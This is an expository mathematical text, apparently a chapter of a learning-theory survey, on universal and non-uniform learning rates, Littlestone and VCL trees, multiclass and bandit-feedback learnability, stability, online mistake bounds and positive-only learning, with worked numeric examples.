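On a countable domain, a learner can approach the best possible error by memorizing. It gives each instance its majority label in the sample and labels every unseen instance 0. For any fixed distribution, some finite set of instances has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As the sample grows, each of these instances appears often enough for its majority label to be reliable, so the learner's error is eventually at most $\varepsilon$ above the best possible.

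Bousquet and colleagues note that every form of ERM over the class of all labellings of the whole numbers is consistent. This does not contradict the earlier proof that the class is not non-uniformly learnable. That proof moved the distribution to a new block of numbers whenever the sample size increased, whereas in the definition of consistency the distribution is fixed before the sample size grows.

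Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the memorizing rule in their textbook to question whether consistency is a useful guarantee, since the rule draws no conclusion about instances it has not seen. Its convergence can also be extremely slow. Give the number $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac1{\log_2(i+1)}-\frac1{\log_2(i+2)},\qquad i=1,2,\dots,$$

and let every label be 1. A sample of $m$ examples contains at most $m$ different numbers, and even the $m$ most probable ones leave out a probability of $1/\log_2(m+2)$. The rule's error is therefore at least 10% after 1,000 examples, 5% after a million and 2.5% after a trillion. A learner that tries the two constants before anything else makes no errors after one example.

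A learner that outputs 0 until it has a trillion examples, and only then starts to use them, can still be consistent. Consistency is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it gives no reason to prefer one consistent learner over another.

### Exponential, linear and arbitrarily slow rates

Bousquet and colleagues study universal learning, where the distribution is also fixed first but the question is how fast the error falls. They prove that in the realizable setting every class with at least three hypotheses has one of three optimal rates: $e^{-m}$, $1/m$, or arbitrarily slow. In the last case, for every learner and every function $R$ that goes to zero, there is a distribution on which the expected error is above $R(m)$ for infinitely many $m$.

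Thresholds on the whole numbers, with $h_a(x)=1$ if $x<a$ and 0 otherwise, can be learned at an exponential rate. The learner puts the threshold at the smallest number it has seen with label 0, or outputs the constant 1 if it has seen none. Let $b$ be the smallest number with label 0 that has positive probability, and let $p$ be its probability. Once $b$ appears in the sample, the learner makes no more errors, so its expected error is at most $(1-p)^m$. For $p=0.01$ and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.004%.

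The PAC rate for this class is still only $1/m$, because $p$ may change with the sample size. Suppose $D$ puts probability $1/m$ on $b$ and the rest on $b+1$. The sample misses $b$ with probability about 37%, and the learner then mislabels it, so the expected error is about $0.37/m$. The error falls exponentially for each distribution, but the highest error over all distributions falls only as $1/m$. On the real line, there need not be a smallest instance with label 0, and no learner for thresholds there has a rate better than $1/m$.

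The difference comes from whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree has an instance at each node and one branch for each of its two labels, and for every finite path from the root, some hypothesis in the class produces all the labels on the path. For thresholds on the real line, binary search gives an infinite tree, with $\frac12$ at the root, $\frac14$ and $\frac34$ below it, and so on. Thresholds on the whole numbers have Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, because a label 0 at $x$ leaves only the finitely many thresholds up to $x$, so every path that takes such a branch must end.

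The optimal rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. In that case, some strategy for predicting labels one at a time makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence each of whose finite beginnings fits some hypothesis. The strategy changes its predictor only after a mistake. On random examples from a fixed distribution, it eventually settles on a predictor with true error 0, because a predictor with positive error would almost surely make another mistake. So for some $t$ that depends on the distribution, the predictor after $t$ examples has true error 0 with probability at least $\frac34$.

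The learner can now split its sample into batches of $t$ examples, run the strategy on each and take a majority vote. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the predictors are imperfect. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by $e^{-m/(8t)}$, which is about 0.0004% for $t=100$ and $m=10{,}000$. Since the learner does not know $t$, it must also choose the batch size from the data.

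If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal rate depends on a second kind of tree, named VCL after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone. Its root has one instance, each node at the next level has two, and so on. A node with $k$ instances has a branch for each of their $2^k$ labellings, and every finite path must again fit some hypothesis. If the class has no infinite VCL tree, the learner can eventually find a number $k$ and rule out at least one labelling of every $k$ instances. What remains behaves like a class of VC dimension below $k$, so the one-inclusion learner has an error of order $k/m$. If the class has an infinite VCL tree, its optimal rate is arbitrarily slow. The earlier class in which the labels on each block determine the next block consists of the paths of an infinite VCL tree, so it requires arbitrarily slow rates although it shatters no infinite set.

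Letting a guarantee depend on the distribution does not always improve on PAC rates. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi that for every $d$, there is a class of VC dimension $d$ such that every learner has, for some distribution, an expected error of at least $cd/m$ for infinitely many $m$. The constant $c$ can be as close to $\frac12$ as we like.

ERM can also be far from the optimal rate. Take disjoint blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on instances, and let each hypothesis assign label 1 to at least half of one block and 0 to everything else. The optimal rate is exponential. A learner can achieve it by predicting 0 until it sees a label 1, which reveals the block and leaves finitely many hypotheses. Now suppose that every label is 0 and that a block of 1,024 equally likely instances has total probability 1%. Of 25,600 examples, an expected 256 fall in that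 block, so with probability at least $\frac12$ at least half of the block remains unseen. A hypothesis that assigns 1 to the unseen instances and 0 to everything else fits the sample, and if ERM returns it, its error is at least 0.5%. With a suitable sequence of ever larger blocks, an ERM that picks such hypotheses can be slower than any given rate.

### Neither notion contains the other

Some classes with an exponential universal rate are not non-uniformly learnable. In an example by Bousquet and colleagues, each instance is a finite set $T$ of real numbers, and the hypothesis $h_y$ labels $T$ with 1 if $T$ contains $y$. Once a set $T$ is labeled 1, only the finitely many numbers in $T$ remain as candidates for $y$, so there is no infinite Littlestone tree and the rate is exponential.

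The class is not a countable union of VC classes. It has uncountably many hypotheses, so at least one class in any such union must be infinite, but every infinite set of these hypotheses has infinite VC dimension. To shatter $k$ instances, we choose $2^k$ of the numbers that index hypotheses in the set, assign each a different labelling, and let the $i$th instance contain the numbers whose labelling has a 1 in position $i$. For example, with $k=2$, we can assign the labellings 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The instances are then $\{3,4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, and the hypotheses $h_1,\dots,h_4$ produce all four labellings.

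The signs of polynomials are the opposite case. They are non-uniformly learnable, with error that can fall as $C_h/m$ for every target $h$ in the class, but they shatter every finite set, so they have an infinite VCL tree and require arbitrarily slow universal rates. Both hold because Bousquet and colleagues call a distribution realizable if the infimum of the true errors in the class is 0, even when no hypothesis attains it, as with the labels that alternate on ever shorter intervals. If we counted only distributions whose target belongs to the class, the constants $C_h$ would give every non-uniformly learnable class a universal rate of $1/m$. The example with finite sets of numbers does not depend on this convention.

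An exponential universal rate may also be of little help at a realistic sample size. Take a separate block of $k$ instances for each $k$, and let the class contain every hypothesis that labels some subset of one block 1 and everything else 0. By the same reasoning as before, this class has an exponential rate, but its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the instances are uniform on the block of a million and the target is a random subset of it. No learner can do better than guess on unseen instances, so the expected error is at least $\frac12(1-10^{-6})^m$. This lower bound is 49.95% after 1,000 examples and 18% after a million. It decays exponentially, but takes almost 700,000 examples to halve.

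Because the class is countable, a learner can assign weights to its hypotheses and use the non-uniform guarantee to state in advance that subsets of the largest blocks need millions of examples. The universal guarantee has constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so it gives no sample size to check. It is more useful for describing the shape of a learning curve than for deciding how much data to collect.

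### Universal rates with noisy labels

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended the classification to arbitrary distributions, with the expected excess error over the best hypothesis in place of the error. The same two trees decide the rate, but there are now four cases instead of three:

| Class | Example | Realizable rate | Agnostic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
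| finite | any two or more hypotheses | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-m}$ |
| infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | thresholds on the whole numbers | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-o(m)}$ |
| infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | thresholds on the real line | $1/m$ | $o(m^{-1/2})$ |
| infinite VCL tree | signs of polynomials | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The notation $e^{-o(m)}$ means that any rate $e^{-\psi(m)}$ with $\psi(m)/m \to 0$ is achievable, such as $e^{-m/\ln m}$. But every learner has a distribution on which its excess error is not bounded by $Ce^{-cm}$ for any constants $C, c > 0$. For classes with rate $o(m^{-1/2})$, one learner has an excess error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt m$ on every distribution, but no learner achieves a specific faster rate, such as $1/(\sqrt m\ln m)$, on all distributions.

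The result for finite classes is consistent with the earlier lower bound of order $1/\sqrt m$ for two hypotheses, because in that bound the label is a coin whose bias shrinks as the sample grows, while here the distribution stays fixed. A finite class then has a smallest positive difference $\gamma$ between the error of a hypothesis and the lowest error in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, ERM returns a hypothesis that is not among the best with probability at most $|\mathcal H|e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, $\gamma=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.4%. The argument fails for infinite classes, where the positive differences can be arbitrarily small under one distribution.

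The proof of the $o(m^{-1/2})$ rate uses partial concepts. Once a learner has ruled out some labelling of every $k$ instances, it has a rule about which labellings can occur rather than a smaller set of total hypotheses. This rule corresponds to a partial class of finite VC dimension, and Hanneke and Moran had to develop a new analysis of universal rates for such classes.

### Constants that depend only on the instances

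In some problems, the instances are fixed before the labels are. Devale and colleagues give the example of an email provider that has a large archive and decides only later whether to predict spam, phishing or urgency. The natural guarantee can depend on the distribution of the emails but must hold for every labelling task. This is marginal-nonuniform learning, which Hanneke and colleagues characterized in the realizable setting. One of their motivating examples is linear classification in a high-dimensional space when the data lie in a subspace of much lower dimension.

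For a finite class, the rate is exponential. Suppose any two hypotheses that disagree with positive probability disagree with probability at least $s$. Then, for every target, a hypothesis that fits the sample has positive error with probability at most $|\mathcal H|(1-s)^m$. For an infinite class of finite VC dimension the rate is $1/m$, and for a class of infinite VC dimension no fixed rate is possible.

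For the class of all labellings of the whole numbers, the memorizing rule's error is at most the probability of the numbers missing from the sample. This probability does not depend on the target, and it goes to zero as the sample grows, for every marginal distribution. So the class is marginal-nonuniformly learnable if we do not require a fixed rate, although it is not non-uniformly learnable.

The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 shows that signs of polynomials are not marginal-nonuniformly learnable. Suppose the interval is divided into $2m$ equal pieces and each piece is labeled by a coin toss. Some polynomial produces these labels, and $m$ examples miss at least half of the pieces, so every learner's expected error is at least $\frac14$. The marginal distribution is the same for every $m$, so no guarantee is possible with a constant that depends only on the marginal. Non-uniform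 and marginal-nonuniform learnability are therefore also incomparable. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes are marginal-nonuniformly learnable when no rate is required.

They describe the boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates in two ways, by the VC dimension and by the VC-eluder dimension. Steve Hanneke and Mingyue Xu had introduced the VC-eluder dimension in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024). This dimension is the largest $d$ for which there is an infinite sequence of labelled blocks of $d$ points where the hypotheses that agree with all earlier labels always shatter the next block. It is never larger than the VC dimension, since the first block is a shattered set.

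Devale and colleagues prove that the two descriptions agree, because the VC-eluder dimension is infinite exactly when the VC dimension is. Suppose that the VC dimension is infinite, and choose any shattered block of $d$ points. The labellings of the block divide the class into at most $2^d$ groups. A finite union of classes with finite VC dimension also has finite VC dimension, so at least one group has infinite VC dimension. Label the block as this group does, choose another block of $d$ points that the group shatters, and continue. This works for every $d$, so the VC-eluder dimension is infinite. The same argument with "infinite" in place of "infinite VC dimension" and $d=1$ shows that the VC-eluder dimension is at least 1 for every infinite class.

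The VC dimension and the VC-eluder dimension can be very different even when both are finite, and the leading term in the error is then of order $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC-eluder dimension. In an example by Devale and colleagues, the instances are $M$ special points and all the whole numbers. The class contains every labelling of the special points that is 0 on the whole numbers, and every hypothesis that labels exactly one whole number 1 and everything else 0. The VC dimension is $M$, but the VC-eluder dimension is 1 because the special points contain only finitely many disjoint pairs.

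The learner uses part of the sample to discard the hypotheses that do not fit. After enough examples, a fresh sample almost never contains $d+1$ points that the remaining hypotheses shatter. The number of examples needed depends on the marginal distribution. If the instances are uniform on $M=1{,}000$ points, the expected fraction of points not yet seen is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.0045% after 10,000. The PAC rate $M/m$ is still 10% at $m=10{,}000$ examples, because it must hold for distributions that change with $m$.

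### Competing with a multiple of the best error

With noisy labels, the advantage disappears and the optimal rate is the same as in PAC learning, because the earlier lower bounds, of order $1/\sqrt m$ for two hypotheses and $\sqrt{d/m}$ for a class of VC dimension $d$, each use a single marginal distribution. Devale and colleagues point out that even a learner that knows the marginal distribution exactly cannot improve on this rate.

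The advantage returns if the learner only has to compete with $(1+\lambda)$ times the best error, for some fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The rates are then the same as in the realizable setting: $e^{-m}$ for finite classes, $1/m$ for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow otherwise.

The reason is clearest for a finite class. Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis, and let $h$ be one with $L_D(h)>(1+\lambda)L_D(h^*)$. Let $s$ be the probability that they disagree, and let $q$ be the probability that $h^*$ is wrong when they do. Exactly one of them is wrong at each disagreement, so the difference between their errors is $s(1-2q)$. The error of $h^*$ is at least $sq$. Hence

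$$s(1-2q)>\lambda sq,\quad\text{which gives}\quad q<\frac1{2+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda=0.1$, this means that $h^*$ is right in more than 52.4% of the disagreements. Without the factor $1+\lambda$, the labels there could be nearly fair coin flips, with a bias too small for the sample to detect. If two hypotheses disagree only on such labels, their errors are within a factor $1+\lambda$ of each other, so choosing the worse one does not count against the learner.

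If $s_0$ is the smallest positive probability of disagreement between two hypotheses, ERM therefore exceeds $(1+\lambda)L_D(h^*)$ in expectation by at most

$$|\mathcal H|\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda^2s_0}{19}\,m\Big).$$

For ten hypotheses, $\lambda=0.1$ and $s_0=0.2$, the bound is 0.027% at 100,000 examples, but it exceeds 1 at 10,000.

For infinite VC classes, the optimal excess is of order $d/(\lambda m)$, where $d$ is again the VC-eluder dimension, plus a term that depends on the marginal distribution and shrinks exponentially. In the example with 1,000 special points and 100,000 examples, setting the constants to 1 gives $\sqrt{M/m}=10\%$ for exact competition. For $\lambda=0.1$, the term $1/(\lambda m)$ is 0.01%. If the best error is 1% and the exponential term is negligible, the two error bounds are 11% and about 1.1%.

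With noisy labels, the learner cannot discard every hypothesis that fails to fit the whole sample, because none may fit. Devale and colleagues instead work with small random subsamples, which a good hypothesis will often fit perfectly because it is rarely wrong. Their learner trains one candidate for each subset of the first third of the sample that some hypothesis fits. It trains the candidate on the second third, using only the hypotheses that agree with the subset, and then uses the last third to choose among the candidates.

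The weights for this choice treat each example as belonging to the subset with probability $\lambda^2/1024$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and 100,000 examples, the average subset size under these weights is only a third of an example, too small to narrow down the class. There can also be up to $2^{m/3}$ subsets, so the learner is useful for proving the rate but is not a practical method.

### Depending on the comparator or on the labels

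When there is noise, no target determines the labels, so constants that "depend on the target" could depend on either the comparator or the label distribution. SRM's sample size depends on the comparator, while the constants of Devale and colleagues depend on the label distribution, which gives the probability of each label at every instance.

If the labels come from a hypothesis in the class and we take that hypothesis as the comparator, the two versions are the same. Otherwise they can be very different, because the best hypothesis may change with the marginal distribution even when the label probabilities stay the same. We saw that signs of polynomials do not satisfy the version based on label distributions, and the same argument applies to every class of infinite VC dimension.

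Such a class shatters disjoint sets $K_1,K_2,\dots$, where $K_n$ has $2n+1$ points. We can find $K_n$ by removing the points used earlier from a large enough shattered set. These sets can replace the blocks of whole numbers in that argument.

In the agnostic setting, therefore, only VC classes are learnable when the constants may depend on the label distribution. If the constants may instead depend on the comparator, every countable union of VC classes is learnable. The second guarantee can cover more classes because the number of examples needed can grow when the marginal distribution requires a more complex hypothesis.

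## Many labels, limited feedback and sequential prediction

The grouping argument, which proves one half of the countable-union theorem for binary labels, uses only the fact that a learner cannot know the labels of unseen points, so it extends to many other settings. The proof of the other half relies on SRM and therefore on uniform convergence, which can fail even where learning is possible.

### Unboundedly many labels

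When there are infinitely many possible labels, ERM can fail on a class that is PAC learnable. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, give an example whose instances are the whole numbers. For every set $A$ of whole numbers that is finite or has a finite complement, the hypothesis $h_A$ labels each member of $A$ with "$A$" and every other number with $*$.

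A single label other than $*$ reveals the target. A good form of ERM therefore returns $h_A$ if it sees the label $A$, and $h_\emptyset$ if it sees only $*$. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if the target is some $h_A$ where $A$ has probability above $\varepsilon$ and no example falls in $A$, so 29 examples are enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. A bad form of ERM, when it sees only $*$, returns $h_A$ with $A$ equal to all the numbers it has not seen, which also fits the sample. If the target is $h_\emptyset$ and the instances are uniform on the first million numbers, its error after 1,000 examples is at least 99.9%.

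In multiclass learning, the DS dimension, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, replaces the VC dimension. A class shatters $k$ points in this sense if it produces a finite, nonempty set of labellings of them in which every labelling has, for each point, another labelling in the set that differs from it only at that point. With two labels, only the set of all $2^k$ labellings has this property. With more labels, other sets do too, such as the six labellings 12, 32, 34, 54, 56 and 16 of two points. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Their learner first produces a short list of possible labels for each instance.

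An older candidate, the Natarajan dimension, requires two labels at each of $k$ points and all $2^k$ combinations of them. The six labellings above do not include all four combinations for any choice of two labels at each point. The Natarajan dimension characterizes learnability when the number of labels is finite, but Brukhim and colleagues constructed a class with infinitely many labels and Natarajan dimension 1 that is not PAC learnable.

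The countable-union theorem still holds with the DS dimension. Group the hypotheses as before by $m_{\mathcal H}(\frac18,\frac17,h)\le n$, and suppose that a group shatters $k$ points. Draw the target uniformly from the finite set of labellings. Even if the learner knew the labels of all the other points, at least two equally likely labels would remain for an unseen point, so its prediction there is wrong with probability at least $\frac12$. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and the DS dimension of the group is at most $2n$. (The set must be finite, because there is no uniform distribution on an infinite one.)

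For the converse, we train a separate learner for each class on half of the sample and compare the results on the other half, adding the usual term $\sqrt{\ln n/t}$ for the $n$th class. This replaces SRM and does not require uniform convergence within any class.

### Hearing only whether a guess was right

In the bandit version of the problem, the learner sees an instance, guesses its label and finds out only whether the guess was right. After $m$ rounds it returns a hypothesis. Shaeiri (2026) determined the optimal uniform sample size for this problem in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors.

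When the number of labels is bounded, this feedback is almost as good as full labels. If the class gives each instance at most $K$ different labels, the learner can guess uniformly from a list of $K$ labels that includes them all. If the true label is on the list, the guess is right with probability $1/K$, and a correct guess reveals the label. Otherwise, every hypothesis in the class is wrong on that example, so losing it does not affect the comparison between them.

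With an unbounded number of labels, no uniform guarantee is possible. *Non-Uniform Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang, 2025) gives a combinatorial characterization of the classes that are still non-uniformly learnable, for both random examples and sequential prediction, in the realizable and agnostic settings.

The grouping argument gives a condition of this kind for random examples. Suppose the hypotheses with $m_{\mathcal H}(\frac18,\frac17,h)\le n$ give some instance $K$ different labels, and let $D$ always draw that instance. Until a guess is right, the learner is told only that its guesses are wrong, so it can try at most $n$ labels and then name one more in its final answer. If the true label is equally likely to be any of the $K$, the learner succeeds with probability at most $(n+1)/K$. This probability must be at least $\frac67$, so $K\le\frac76(n+1)$.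 Each group therefore has finite DS dimension and a bounded number of labels per instance.

Conversely, suppose a class is a countable union of classes with these two properties. The learner gives the $n$th class a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the examples. It uses half of them to train a candidate by random guessing, and tests the candidate on the other half by guessing the labels that the candidate predicts. It then returns the candidate with the lowest sum of test error and a Hoeffding term for the number of tests. The number of examples for any fixed class grows with $m$, so the learner eventually competes with every hypothesis in that class.

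Hanneke and colleagues mention a simple case, the constant functions $h_1,h_2,\dots$, where $h_k$ gives every instance the label $k$. With full labels, one noiseless example identifies the target. With bandit feedback, the learner guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on until it is right, which takes $k$ examples if the target is $h_k$. This number depends on the target but not on the distribution. Some growth is unavoidable, because by the bound on $K$ at least one of the first 1,200 constants needs more than 1,000 examples. Each constant on its own is a class with one label per instance, so the general learner also handles noisy labels.

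Hanneke and colleagues also constructed a class that is non-uniformly learnable with full labels, even in sequential prediction, but not with bandit feedback, even on random examples. For a small example of how this can happen, let each instance be an infinite sequence of distinct real numbers. For every real number $r$, the hypothesis $h_r$ gives a sequence the label $i$ if $r$ is its $i$th entry, and 0 if $r$ is not in it.

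- *Full labels:* The learner predicts 0 until it makes a mistake. The true label $i$ then reveals the target as the $i$th entry of the sequence, so it makes at most one mistake.
- *Bandit feedback:* The first mistake reveals only that $r$ is somewhere in the sequence. Suppose the class were non-uniformly learnable. If one of the groups had infinitely many hypotheses, a sequence listing infinitely many of their numbers would receive infinitely many labels from the group, which the bound on $K$ rules out. So every group would be finite and the whole class countable, but there are uncountably many real numbers.

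Bandit feedback makes no such difference to universal learning, where the constants may also depend on the distribution. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Shaeiri and Zhang, 2025) shows this for random examples, and *For Universal Multiclass Online Learning, Bandit Feedback and Full Supervision are Equivalent* (Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang, 2025) shows it for sequential prediction. In the example, the learner can try the numbers in the sequence in order, moving on after each mistake. It eventually reaches $r$, but the time this takes depends on the position of $r$ in the sequence, not only on $r$.

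### Stability in general loss minimization

Many learning problems have no labels. In the general problem, each hypothesis $h$ has a loss $f(h;z)$ on each example $z$, and the learner wants a low expected loss $F(h)$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that such problems can be learnable even when uniform convergence and ERM fail.

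In their example, the hypotheses are vectors of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each example is an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, one per coordinate. The loss of $h$ is its length after we set to 0 every coordinate whose toss was tails. The zero vector is best, with loss 0. A given coordinate comes up tails in all $m$ examples with probability $2^{-m}$, and since there are infinitely many coordinates, almost surely at least one does. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has no loss on the sample, so ERM may return it at any sample size, but its expected loss is $\frac12$. Better tie-breaking would not solve the problem in general, because a small extra term in the loss makes a bad vector the only minimizer.

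We can fix this by minimizing the average loss on the sample plus $\frac\lambda2\|h\|^2$, where $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$. In the example, this gives the vector 0. In general, suppose the loss is convex in $h$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $\hat h$ be the minimizer, and let $\hat h'$ be the minimizer after we replace one of the $m$ examples.

1. Because of the quadratic term, the objective at $\hat h'$ is at least $\frac\lambda2\|\hat h'-\hat h\|^2$ above its minimum.
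2. The vector $\hat h'$ is optimal for a sample that differs in one example, so the objective at $\hat h'$ is at most $\frac{2L}m\|\hat h'-\hat h\|$ above its minimum.
3. Together these give $\|\hat h'-\hat h\|\le\frac{4L}{\lambda m}$, so the loss on any example changes by at most $\frac{4L^2}{\lambda m}$.

This property is called stability. It limits overfitting, because a hypothesis trained on an example can't do much better on it than a hypothesis trained without it. On average, the expected loss of $\hat h$ is therefore at most $\frac{4L^2}{\lambda m}$ above its loss on the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the result for vectors of bounded length, but the same steps work without a bound. With $\lambda=L\sqrt{8/m}$, they give

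$$E[F(\hat h)]\le F(h)+L\sqrt{\frac2m}\,\big(1+\|h\|^2\big)\quad\text{for every vector }h.$$

This is a non-uniform guarantee in which the sample size depends on the comparator's length instead of its class. For $L=1$ and an expected excess loss of at most 0.1, it takes 800 examples to compete with a vector of length 1 and 20,000 for one of length 3.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that, for bounded losses, a problem is learnable with one sample size for all distributions if and only if some rule is stable and its empirical loss approaches the minimum as the sample grows. Stability alone is easy to obtain. For example, a rule that uses only $\sqrt m$ of its $m$ examples is unaffected when we replace any of the others. It is harder to combine stability with a nearly minimal empirical loss. Because the theorem is about whether such a rule exists, it does not provide a number like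 the VC dimension that we could calculate for a class.

### Predicting one label at a time

Sequential prediction runs for infinitely many rounds. In each round, the learner sees an instance, predicts its label (0 or 1) and then sees the true label. An opponent picks the target before the first round and may choose the instances to cause as many mistakes as possible. A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes over all rounds.

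The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest Littlestone tree, or infinite if there are trees of every finite depth. If the dimension is $d$, an opponent can force $d$ mistakes by following a tree of depth $d$ and always choosing the branch that the learner did not predict. Nick Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm never makes more than $d$ mistakes. It keeps a set of hypotheses that could still be the target, splits them by the label they give the current instance, and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. After a mistake, it keeps only the other part, which has a lower dimension than the whole set. If both parts had the dimension of the whole set, we could join their trees under the current instance and get a deeper tree.

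A class is non-uniformly online learnable if each hypothesis $h$ has a finite mistake bound that holds for every sequence of instances. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* proves that this holds exactly when the class is a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension. One direction again groups the hypotheses, here by mistake bound. The hypotheses with bound $n$ cannot have a Littlestone tree of depth $n+1$, because an opponent could use it to force $n+1$ mistakes.

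This condition is much stricter than the one for random samples. Thresholds at rational points satisfy it because they are countable, so each can form its own class. Thresholds at all real points have VC dimension 1, but they are not non-uniformly online learnable, because an opponent can make any deterministic learner wrong in every round. The opponent keeps an interval of possible thresholds, presents its midpoint, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and moves to a smaller closed interval strictly inside the half that agrees with this label. These intervals have a real number in common, and the threshold at that number matches every label. The opponent can fix this threshold in advance because it can work out all of a deterministic learner's predictions.

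Signs of polynomials are not online learnable either, since degree 1 includes thresholds at all real points. They become online learnable if the instances are whole numbers, because a polynomial's sign then changes only finitely often, so there are only countably many labellings.

Drawing the instances at random does not weaken the condition if the mistake bound must hold with probability 1 for every distribution. If a learner exceeds the bound on some finite sequence, a distribution that gives positive probability to every instance in that sequence will produce it with positive probability.

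### Counting the mistakes

Let $\mathcal H$ be the union of classes $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$ with Littlestone dimensions $d_1,d_2,\dots$. The learner in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* works as follows:

1. For each class $\mathcal H_n$, it runs a separate copy of the standard optimal algorithm and counts the copy's mistakes $e_n$.
2. In each round, it predicts the same label as the copy with the lowest $e_n+n$.
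3. When it hears the true label, it adds 1 to $e_n$ for every copy that was wrong, including those it did not follow.

Suppose the target is in $\mathcal H_k$. Then $e_k$ never exceeds $d_k$, so the lowest sum never exceeds $M=d_k+k$. The learner therefore only follows copies with $n\le M$, and it stops following the $n$th copy after at most $M-n+1$ mistakes. The total is at most $M(M+1)/2$ mistakes, slightly better than the paper's bound of $M^2$. For $d_k=5$ and $k=10$, the two bounds are 120 and 225.

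A simpler learner goes through the classes in order and abandons $\mathcal H_n$ after $d_n+1$ mistakes. Its mistake bound includes the dimensions of all earlier classes. If the first three classes have dimension 100 and the target is in a fourth class of dimension 1, this bound is 304, while the bound for running the copies in parallel is 15.

Weights reduce the number of mistakes further. Give the $n$th copy the weight $w(n)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. Predict by a weighted vote, and halve the weight of every copy that is wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, copies with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most $\frac34$ of its previous value. The weight of the $k$th copy never falls below $w(k)2^{-d_k}$. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

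$$\frac{d_k+\log_2\frac1{w(k)}}{\log_2\frac43}\approx2.41\Big(d_k+\log_2\frac1{w(k)}\Big).$$

With the weights $6/(\pi^2n^2)$, this is 29 mistakes for $d_k=5$ and $k=10$. The order of the classes now has only a logarithmic effect, as in SRM.

When labels are arbitrary, no learner can keep the number of mistakes finite, so the standard measure is regret, the learner's mistakes minus the comparator's. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* gives a randomized learner whose expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $(\sqrt{d_n}+\log n)\sqrt T$ against every comparator in $\mathcal H_n$, up to further logarithmic factors. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable for any class with at least two hypotheses. If a class is not a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension, no learner can guarantee regret of order $T^{1-\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon>0$, even if the constant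 can depend on the comparator.

### Learning from positive examples only

Sometimes the sample contains only instances with label 1, such as confirmed cases of a disease. The sample is then drawn from $D$ restricted to the target's positive instances, but the learner's error counts mistakes on all instances. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when the learner must return a member of the class.

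One of their examples consists of the sets

$$h_a=\{1,2\}\cup\{m:m\ge a\},\qquad a=3,4,5,\dots,$$

where a set stands for the hypothesis that labels its members 1. The VC dimension is 1, because every set contains 1 and 2, and a set that contains 5 also contains 9.

No single sample size works for the whole class. Fix any learner and any sample size $m$, and suppose that each of the $m$ examples is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The learner returns some $h_b$, and for a large enough $N$, $b\le N$ with probability at least 99%. Now let $D$ give probability $\frac14$ to each of 1 and 2 and $\frac12$ to $N$, and let the target be $h_{N+1}$. Since $N$ is not in the target, it never appears in the sample, which therefore has the same distribution as before. With probability at least 99%, the learner's set contains $N$, so its error is at least $\frac12$.

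The class is non-uniformly learnable, however. If the sample contains numbers above 2, the learner returns $h_i$, where $i$ is the smallest of them. Otherwise, it returns $h_m$ (or $h_3$ if $m<3$). Suppose the target is $h_a$ and $m\ge a$. There are two kinds of error to check:

- *Numbers wrongly labelled 1.* There are none. Any number above 2 in the sample is at least $a$, and $m$ is also at least $a$, so the learner's set is contained in the target.
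- *Numbers wrongly labelled 0.* These are the numbers from $a$ up to the start of the learner's tail, and none of them is in the sample. If they have probability above $\varepsilon$ among positive instances, take the shortest run of numbers starting at $a$ whose probability exceeds $\varepsilon$. The whole sample misses this run, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner therefore needs $\max(a,29)$ examples, which is 29 for $h_{10}$ and 500 for $h_{500}$.

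The difficulty is that the learner must return a member of the class. A learner that could return any set would answer $\{1,2\}$ when it had seen nothing else, and would never give label 1 to a number whose true label is 0. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with a single sample size if and only if it has finite VC dimension and a second property. Given a positive sample, a point is forced if it belongs to every hypothesis in the class that contains the sample. The second property is that for every $\eta>0$ there is a length $k$ such that every positive sample has a list of $k$ hypotheses containing it, with each unforced point in at most a fraction $\eta$ of the list. The sets $h_a$ lack this property. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, the only forced points are 1 and 2, but a large enough number belongs to every set on any finite list.

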